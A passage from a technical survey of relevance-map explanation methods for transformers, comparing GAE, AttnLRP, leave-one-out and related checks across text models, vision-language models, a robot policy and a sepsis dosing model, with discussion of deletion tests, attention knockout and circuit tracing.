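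You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, measured how closely several methods approximate it. They used BERT, an encoder, on IMDB and on SST, a set of shorter film reviews, and did not include GAE. They also ran deletion tests and took the difference between the two orders, where higher is better:

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion |
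|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, conservative LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation. Skipping that rule improved agreement most in the middle and later layers.

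The top row of the table casts more doubt on the tests themselves. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a token, yet its ranking does worse in the deletion test than both LRP methods, and on IMDB it gets only about half their score. Redundancy probably explains this. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing either word alone may change nothing, even if removing both may reverse the model's prediction. Leave-one-out then gives each word a score near zero. A deletion test removes many tokens at once, so it favours methods that rank both words highly.

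The two tests therefore measure different things, and a map can't be expected to do well on both. Leave-one-out is better for checking whether the model would still have written "soaked" without "umbrella". A deletion curve is better for judging whether the prediction depended on a whole group of highlighted words.

You et al. also found that AttnLRP can give different explanations for the same function. For example, if the result of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is divided equally at each multiplication, the shares depend on the order of multiplication. The three inputs get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The maps for two small networks that differed only in this order had a correlation of 0.79. GAE has a similar defect, since adding a constant to every value vector can change its map without changing the model.

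### A robot that acts on masked images

Removing part of a robot's input can have physical consequences. Agrawal and colleagues let a simulated robot carry out the actions it chose while part of its camera image was missing.

The robot used Evo-1, a policy that combines a 14-layer language model with a separate action decoder. The action decoder starts from noise and refines it into a sequence of 50 actions in 32 steps. GRAF-VLA, the method under test, applies GLIMPSE's version of the relevance update to the language model and averages the rows of R instead of reading a single row. It adds relevance from the action decoder's cross-attention, weighting the language model's relevance by 0.9 and the action decoder's by 0.1.

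The target is the sum of the action decoder's squared outputs over all 32 steps, so clipping keeps links that make these outputs larger. An image patch that only makes them smaller gets no relevance, even if the robot depends on it to do the task correctly.

At each new observation, Agrawal and colleagues recomputed the map, masked the highest-ranked patches and let the robot carry out the next group of actions. They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with a ranking by average raw attention, using either early layers or all layers. The benchmarks were Meta-World, with 50 manipulation tasks and one camera, and LIBERO, with 40 tasks and two cameras. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeded:

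| Test | Random | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% masked (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, top 30% masked (lower is better) | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% masked (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
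| LIBERO, top 30% masked (lower is better) | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

The random column largely answers the objection about holes. The robot still succeeds in most episodes with a random tenth of the patches missing, so the damage in the other columns comes mainly from which patches are missing. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because once the robot has made a mistake, it may reach positions it never saw in training and fail for that reason.

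On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA is clearly better than attention at these fractions. On LIBERO, attention from the early layers is better in all three rows, although GRAF-VLA overtakes it when 70% of the patches remain (86.0% against 80.8%). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the second camera lets the robot compensate for missing patches. This doesn't explain why attention did better, because both methods were tested with the same two cameras.

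They also ran a simpler test in which the robot always acted on the complete image. At each observation, they computed the actions the policy would have produced with some patches masked, and measured the distance between the two action sequences. Plain attention did better in 14 of 16 comparisons across the two benchmarks. On Meta-World, masking the 40% of patches ranked highest by attention changed the actions by 19.03, compared with 18.05 for GRAF-VLA's ranking. On LIBERO, attention's advantage over the whole curve was 4.4% for masking and 6.9% for insertion.

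The two kinds of test can disagree because distance measures the size of a change, not its effect on the task. The gripper may still reach the handle after a large change and miss it after a small one. A robot needs to succeed at its task, so the results from complete episodes deserve more weight. However, Agrawal and colleagues chose GRAF-VLA's settings by searching for the best success rates in these same masking and insertion tests, while the attention ranking kept its published settings. The search used different random seeds from the final evaluation, but it covered all the tasks in both benchmarks. Attention's results changed considerably with the choice of layers alone, so tuning the attention ranking might have narrowed the gap on Meta-World.

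GRAF-VLA's maps also highlighted image corners irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues think the vision encoder stores information about the whole scene in these patches. They expect masking these patches to have little effect, because neighbouring patches contain the same local content, but they did not test this. If they are right, the maps correctly identify the vectors the policy uses, but a deletion test on the image would still count the corners as errors.

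The study has no plain version of GAE, so it can't show whether GLIMPSE's weights or the cross-attention made the difference.

### Randomising the model's weights

Another kind of check changes the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones and recomputing the explanation. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. If a method's map stays the same after randomisation, the map can't be showing what the model learned. The paper randomises all layers at once, a single layer on its own, or successive layers until the whole network is random.

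Sarpong and Commey note that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an uninformative map can change too. The best-known methods that fail it are guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Both are older methods that, like GAE, discard negative values during the backward pass.

The main results of the 2021 paper and the later comparisons with GAE don't include a test that randomises the layers from the output downwards. In such a test, the early layers would keep their attention maps and value vectors, while the gradients arriving from above would become random. The dot product gᵢ · vⱼ in GAE's formula would then be positive about half the time, with a typical size proportional to the length of vⱼ. After clipping and averaging over many heads, each entry of Ā might therefore be roughly proportional to attention times the length of the value vector.

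The randomised model's map would therefore keep much of the pattern of the trained model's attention, even though the randomised model's output had become meaningless. If the trained model's heads attend to the salient object in a picture, the randomised model's map may highlight it as well. This prediction comes from the formula and needs an experiment to test it, which would take little compute. A poor result would need careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's parameters, and cites cases in which the choice of task caused the failure.

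### Text and images in decoders

GAE's results in decoders are much better for text than for images. On Llama 2, it ranked words nearly as well as AttnLRP. On images, raw attention ranked the most relevant parts better than GAE over all layers did, both in Shen's tests and in Bousselham and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA. GAE's image maps are still better than chance, since removing their top patches hurt LLaVA more than removing random ones in the FastRM experiments. But a method that needs gradients from every layer should also do better than an average of the attention weights.

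Depth alone can't explain the difference, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, so both models have the same 32 layers and the same kind of attention. The comparison is loose, since the tests used different measures and Bousselham and colleagues may have used an altered formula for GAE, but it suggests that the image patches are responsible. There are hundreds of them, neighbouring ones often contain the same information, and a few act as sinks. The AttnLRP paper also reports noisy gradients in vision transformers and no visible noise in language models, though the vision transformers it tested were image classifiers, not decoders that read patches.

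GAE is a reasonable choice for a text decoder when AttnLRP is too much work to implement. No published score is enough reason to trust a map for a vision-language model, so anyone relying on such a map should first run deletion tests on that model, with random patches and raw attention as comparisons.

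## What the maps show about a model's reasoning, and what they leave out

A relevance map that passes a deletion test identifies inputs that the output depended on. People who use these maps often also want to conclude that the model had a good reason for its output. Two published uses of GAE on decoders draw this conclusion, one in medicine and one in answering questions about pictures.

### A dose recommendation for sepsis

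*Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* uses the hospital records of 19,633 sepsis patients, 9% of whom died. For every four-hour period, its decoder recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The input includes the patient's condition so far, the earlier doses and the desired outcome, survival. It also includes seven severity scores for the next period, which a clinician can set as short-term goals. Six of the scores are for particular organ systems and one is for everything else.

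The paper shows GAE maps for one patient's fifth dose. Time steps 2 and 3 stand out, as does the liver score among the seven severity scores. According to the paper, clinicians can use such maps to judge whether the model's focus is reasonable, and a recommendation based on clinically irrelevant features is probably unsound.

The liver score is one of the goals, but a clinician could easily mistake it for a test result. During training, each goal is the score the patient actually had four hours later, so an early goal also records how the liver was doing by the time of the fifth dose. The map can't show whether the model used the score as a goal or as medical history.

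The map also doesn't show which patient variables the model relied on, such as blood pressure or age. At each time step, the model receives the patient's condition as one token that combines 5 demographic variables with 38 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory values, and GAE gives that token a single score.

The map can justify accepting or rejecting a dose only if the dose depends on the highlighted tokens. The paper's main text reports no test of this. One could change the liver score, or blank out time step 2, and see whether the recommended dose changes more than it does after a similar change elsewhere. Changing the liver score would also show whether a worse score raises or lowers the dose, which a GAE score doesn't show. The time steps also need checking because the paper normalises for the receptive field without giving a formula, and this could have changed which steps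 stand out.

If a faithful map shows that the model relies on something clinically irrelevant, a clinician has good reason to be suspicious of the dose. But the dose can still be wrong even when the map shows that the model relies on the right things. The model also learned to predict the doses that clinicians had given, so a bright time step may mark what doctors usually respond to rather than what would help this patient.

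The maps can work as a warning only if strange maps are more common among bad recommendations than among good ones. A single patient can't show this, and the main text reports no study in which clinicians used the maps. The goals may also matter little on average. In the paper's simulation, a version of the model without the seven scores did almost as well, with an average final severity of 40.38 compared with 40.31 (lower is better). This patient's fifth dose may still have depended on those scores.

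### A truck door and a yellow shirt

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues used LVLM-Interpret to compare the relevance of text and image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They showed the model a picture of a garbage truck and asked about its door in different ways. LLaVA answered "yes, the door is open" to one version and "yes, the door is closed" to another. For the words "open" and "closed", the text had more relevance than the image. When they asked about the colour of a man's shirt, LLaVA answered "yellow" however they phrased the question, and the image had more relevance than the text for that word. They concluded that LLaVA is easier to manipulate when it relies more on the text than on the image.

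The contradiction about the door is real, but the relevance scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If a question asks whether the door is open, the model can copy the word "open" from it. The model has already written "yes" by then, so it would take "open" from the question even if it had based "yes" on the image of the door. "What color is the man's shirt?" contains no color to copy, so the two maps may differ partly because the questions have different forms. The map for "yes" would be more informative about the model's use of the truck, because that word determines the answer.

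The comparison between image and text also depends on whether one sums or averages the scores. LLaVA receives 576 image patches and perhaps a dozen words. If every patch scores 0.001 and every word 0.02, the image has the larger total (0.576 against 0.24), but the average word scores 20 times as high as the average patch.

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues then edited the picture to make the shirt purple and then green, and LLaVA's answer changed to match. Because the edits changed only the colour, they show that the answer depended on it, at least in this picture. The map could not have shown this, because a high score on the shirt means only that the decoder used the vectors at those positions, and those vectors also contain information about shape, texture and nearby objects. Judging by the map alone, LLaVA might have recognised a uniform that is usually yellow.

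The truck example changed the question but kept the picture the same, which shows that the wording could change the answer. To test whether the picture could change it too, one would have to close the door in the picture and ask the same question again.

LVLM-Interpret also offers what it calls a causal interpretation. It takes the 50 image tokens that "yellow" attends to most, infers a graph of dependencies from the attention in the last layer, and picks out tokens that should change the answer if masked. Recolouring the shirt is an actual intervention, but this method only predicts the effect of one, so its predictions need the same kind of testing as a relevance map.

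*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that LLaVA sometimes neglects the picture. Xing, Kuo and colleagues blurred each picture completely and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. On MMVP, the benchmark of difficult pictures that Ben Melech Stan and colleagues drew on, LLaVA's probability fell by less than 30% for 25.3% of the questions, compared with 3.3% of the questions for Cambrian, a model with several image encoders. Blurring shows directly, without a relevance map, that the picture contributed little to an answer.

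### Where information came from and what the model did with it

One of Shen's examples shows how a map can suggest the wrong diagnosis. Asked which sex uses the restroom in a photograph, Qwen2.5-VL answered that both do, but the correct answer was male. The GLIMPSE map highlighted the sinks more than the urinal, and Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the decisive evidence. But the model wrote that the restroom is for both sexes because "it includes urinals and sinks", so it apparently recognised the urinals and drew the wrong conclusion from them. The map shows where the model got its information, and the error may have come afterwards.

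Xing and colleagues found the same separation when they examined 100 questions by hand. Models often failed questions about spatial relations or reasoning even when their heatmaps covered the right region. Cambrian did well at counting, although its heatmaps often covered regions that seemed irrelevant to people. These heatmaps came from a different method, but any map of the input has the same problem.

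GAE's relevance matrix reflects the feed-forward layers only through the gradients, so it can't show how a position transforms the information it has collected. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives an example from LLaVA-1.5-13B. When the model answers a question such as whether some blinds are up or down, the probability of the lower-case answer at the last position rises in the middle layers to between about 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then falls almost to zero as the capitalised word replaces it. A map for "Up" combines both stages into one row of scores, so a reader can't separate finding the answer from formatting it.

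Two models can even have the same map while doing different things with the same information. Suppose a head at the last position gives "Dallas" and "capital" an attention weight of 0.5 each. The value vector for "Dallas" is (2, 0) and the one for "capital" is (0, 2), so the head's output is (1, 1). One model then adds these two numbers to get the logit of "Austin", and another multiplies them:

| | Adds | Multiplies |
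|---|---|---|
| Logit with both words | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient for the attention to each word | 2 | 2 |
| Attention × gradient for each word | 1 | 1 |
| Logit after setting the "Dallas" vector to zero | 1 | 0 |

GAE gives both words the same score in both models, but removing "Dallas" halves the logit in the first model and reduces it to zero in the second. The models combine the two words differently, and a list with one score per word cannot show this. Removing the words separately and then together would distinguish the models.

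### An intermediate step with no token of its own

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A relevance matrix has one column for each input token, so "Texas", which isn't in the prompt, can't receive a score. A map for "Austin" that highlights "Dallas" and "capital" would fit a model that first works out the state equally as well as one that had memorised the answer from similar sentences.

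In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing step in Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing. This method replaces the feed-forward layers with an approximation built from millions of "features", each active only occasionally and many corresponding to a recognisable concept. It then graphs how the active features influence one another and the output. In this graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer that skipped the intermediate step, so the model apparently used both routes.

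Because the graph describes an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

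Later work found the same step in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of learned features. The labels are rough. For example, the group of neurons for "Dallas" includes one that responds mainly to Houston. *ADAG* (2026) automated the labelling for the same model. Its graph for the Texas question shows both positive and negative contributions, whereas GAE clips the negative ones.

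In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100 two-step questions about states and countries. They had a language model sort the features into named groups and found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, relevant features were present but the language model had not grouped them. Suppressing the intermediate group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made the right answer more likely, even on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly.

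Patel and colleagues also give an example in which the important concept isn't in the prompt. After "the highway begins to follow the North", Gemma wrote "Fork", and many active features concerned rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it named the Flathead River. A map for "Fork" could only have highlighted words such as "highway" and "North".

Sometimes an intermediate result is stored at a token that looks meaningless. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when done at the line break. A relevance map for "rabbit" might therefore give the line break a high score, and a reader could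 mistake the line break for an attention sink.

Circuit tracing also has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. It takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". It also requires a trained set of features for the model, unless one works with neurons directly. Grouping the features by hand can take one to two hours per prompt, though Patel and colleagues' automated version costs about five cents for a small graph. A relevance map is still a reasonable way to choose which words to investigate first, but finding the Texas step required examining activity inside the layers.

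### Checking a route by blocking attention

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular connection. It sets the attention scores for that connection to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. If the probability of the answer falls, the connection probably carried useful information.

The experiments in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that blocked attention nine layers at a time also show how much each connection mattered. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, on six types of question that it had answered correctly:

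| Blocked connection | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Last position to the image | negligible or slight |
| Last position to the question, middle layers | up to about 30% for one type of question |
| Question to the image, first few layers | about 60% on average |
| Question to the image, around layer 10 | about 21% on average for four types, less for the other two |

Most visual information therefore reached the last position through the question's positions. GAE gives too little relevance to such indirect routes and tends to assign it to the intermediate position, so high relevance on the text may partly reflect visual information that the question's positions had already picked up.

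This is another reason to be cautious about the garbage truck example. The text could have received more relevance than the image even if the image influenced the answer through the question. LLaVA's contradictory answers make this unlikely for the door, but the relevance scores alone wouldn't rule it out.

Gupta and colleagues show how much a model can rely on an indirect route. In their task with the fruit and the maths puzzle, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the right fruit in 64.9% of cases when no attention was blocked. Accuracy fell to 33.4% when they blocked only the position that generates the fruit's name from attending to the image, and to 15.0% when they also prevented the positions in between from collecting information from the image. Many of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses, since the model often defaulted to "apple" or "banana".

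The same study tested the first token of the prompt, which would look important if judged by attention. It received about 30% of the attention in an example from this model. Blocking it throughout the answer did no harm, and accuracy on the fruit question rose to 71.1%.

Blocking a connection in a knockout experiment shows that the model depended on it, but not what information passed through it. The softmax also redistributes the blocked attention to other tokens, which can disrupt the model in unrelated ways. The smallest model that Gupta and colleagues tested sometimes gave "money", a word from the maths puzzle, as the fruit in the image. And if the same information can reach the answer through layers outside the blocked window, its probability may barely change even though the model normally uses the blocked connection.

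A sensible way to check a particular relevance map would be to block attention to its highest-scoring patches, first from the last position alone and then from the question tokens as well. Blocking the same number of random patches would show how much of the effect comes from the blocking itself. Unlike deleting parts of the picture, blocking attention leaves the image encoder's input intact, so it tests the vectors that the decoder's map describes.

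### Written chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose we ask how much change someone gets from $20 after buying three coffees at $4 each. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8", followed by "The answer is 8". A map for the final "8" will probably give the highest score to the "8" in the reasoning. This may accurately describe how the model predicted that token, because copying the number is the easiest way to predict it.

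The map doesn't show whether the model needed the written steps. It may have obtained 8 by working through them, or it may have been able to answer immediately and written them because training rewarded answers that come with an explanation. In both cases, the final position can copy the result from the text, which gives the same map. Scoring the prompt as well doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the prompt's numbers are relevant in both.

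Two interventions would distinguish these possibilities. The first changes a step and lets the model continue. If we replace "12" with "13" and the model answers 7, it was using the written number. If it still answers 8, it was relying on something else or had corrected the mistake. The second removes the reasoning and prompts for the answer directly. If the model still answers 8, the reasoning wasn't necessary, though the model may use it whenever it is present. A relevance map for the final token is at best evidence about whether the model used the reasoning.

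In the Dallas experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas, without writing any intermediate steps. If it had first written "Dallas is in Texas", a map for "Austin" would probably have highlighted the written "Texas", even though the model could evidently have answered without it.

Gupta and colleagues blocked all attention to the words that LLaVA-OneVision-7B had already written. The model then answered the fruit question in 25.9% of cases instead of 93.8%, and the maths puzzle in 2.7% instead of 83.9%. Some responses got stuck repeating "the fruit". The model clearly needed its earlier words, but largely to keep track of the sentence it was writing. The required format asked for the two answers without any working, so we can't tell from this result whether a model needs the content of its written reasoning. Testing that requires changing a reasoning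 step while keeping the text fluent.

Other researchers have applied circuit tracing to written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step, connecting the input tokens to the output through the active features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence, to detect reasoning that doesn't match what happens inside the model. Unlike a relevance map over the text, such graphs can contain a step that the model never wrote. They still describe a replacement model, so a mismatch between graph and text only suggests a hypothesis about the original model. Suppressing the unwritten step in the original model and checking whether the answer changes would test that hypothesis.

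### Whether models look where people look

Researchers using relevance maps also disagree about whether vision-language models use the same parts of a picture as people do. Xing and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention, while Shen found +0.25 using GLIMPSE maps. Xing and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, and Shen tested Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

Shen blames the explanation method for the negative result, but acknowledges that the models were different and that the sets of pictures may have been too. The method Xing and colleagues used searches for a mask over the picture and penalises large masks. Hiding the highlighted pixels should make the answer much less likely, and showing only those pixels should make it likely again. The search therefore looks for a small set of pixels that controls the answer. Ranking the rest of the picture accurately earns little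 reward in this search, whereas rank correlation counts every location. This makes Shen's objection plausible, though it doesn't explain why the correlation would be negative instead of close to zero.

Xing and colleagues' maps did much better than GAE's in deletion and insertion tests. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP, their deletion score was 0.366 against GAE's 0.778 (lower is better), and their insertion score was 0.811 against GAE's 0.418 (higher is better). But their method searches for masks that do well on almost exactly these measures, which accounts for part of the advantage.

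Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, show how much the choice of method matters for the same model. They asked 60 people to look at pictures divided into a 12-by-12 grid and mark the three patches that mattered most to questions such as whether the picture contains a snowboard. They measured the distance from each map's highest-ranked patch to the nearest of the three patches people chose most often. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average distance was 3.6 patch widths with LVLM-Interpret and 0.9 with their own method, which hides random combinations of patches to estimate how much each contributes to the answer's probability.

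A patch chosen at random would lie about 4.6 patch widths from the centre of such a grid. If the objects tended to be near the middle, LVLM-Interpret's top patch was not much closer to them than a random one. The same model can evidently appear well or badly aligned with people depending on the explanation method. Comparing −0.20 and +0.25 on different models therefore can't show which models attend to the places where people look. Running both methods on both models, with the same pictures, would at least separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

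The best evidence on whether a model's answers depend on the regions people look at comes from deletion tests based on human attention, which require no map of the model. In Shen's tests on Qwen, human attention did better than every automatic method, so Qwen's answers do depend on those regions. The same test on LLaVA would show whether its answers do too, regardless of what its heatmaps look like.

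Agreement with people also doesn't show that heatmaps help them find errors. The 60 people in Zhu and colleagues' study marked patches themselves and didn't use heatmaps to decide whether an answer was right. A study of that would have one group judge answers with heatmaps and another without them, and would count how many wrong answers each group accepted. A third group, given heatmaps from the wrong pictures, would show whether the content of the maps matters or whether people trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Neither the sepsis paper's main text nor the LVLM-Interpret paper reports such a comparison.

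In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples of errors, LLaVA denied that a picture contained a remote control, and the map highlighted a woman's wrist instead of the remote she was holding. Anyone who looks at the picture can see that the answer is wrong, so the map only suggests why. A clinician can't check a recommended sepsis dose so easily. Results from pictures with obvious answers would therefore be weak evidence of whether the maps help clinicians reject a bad recommendation.
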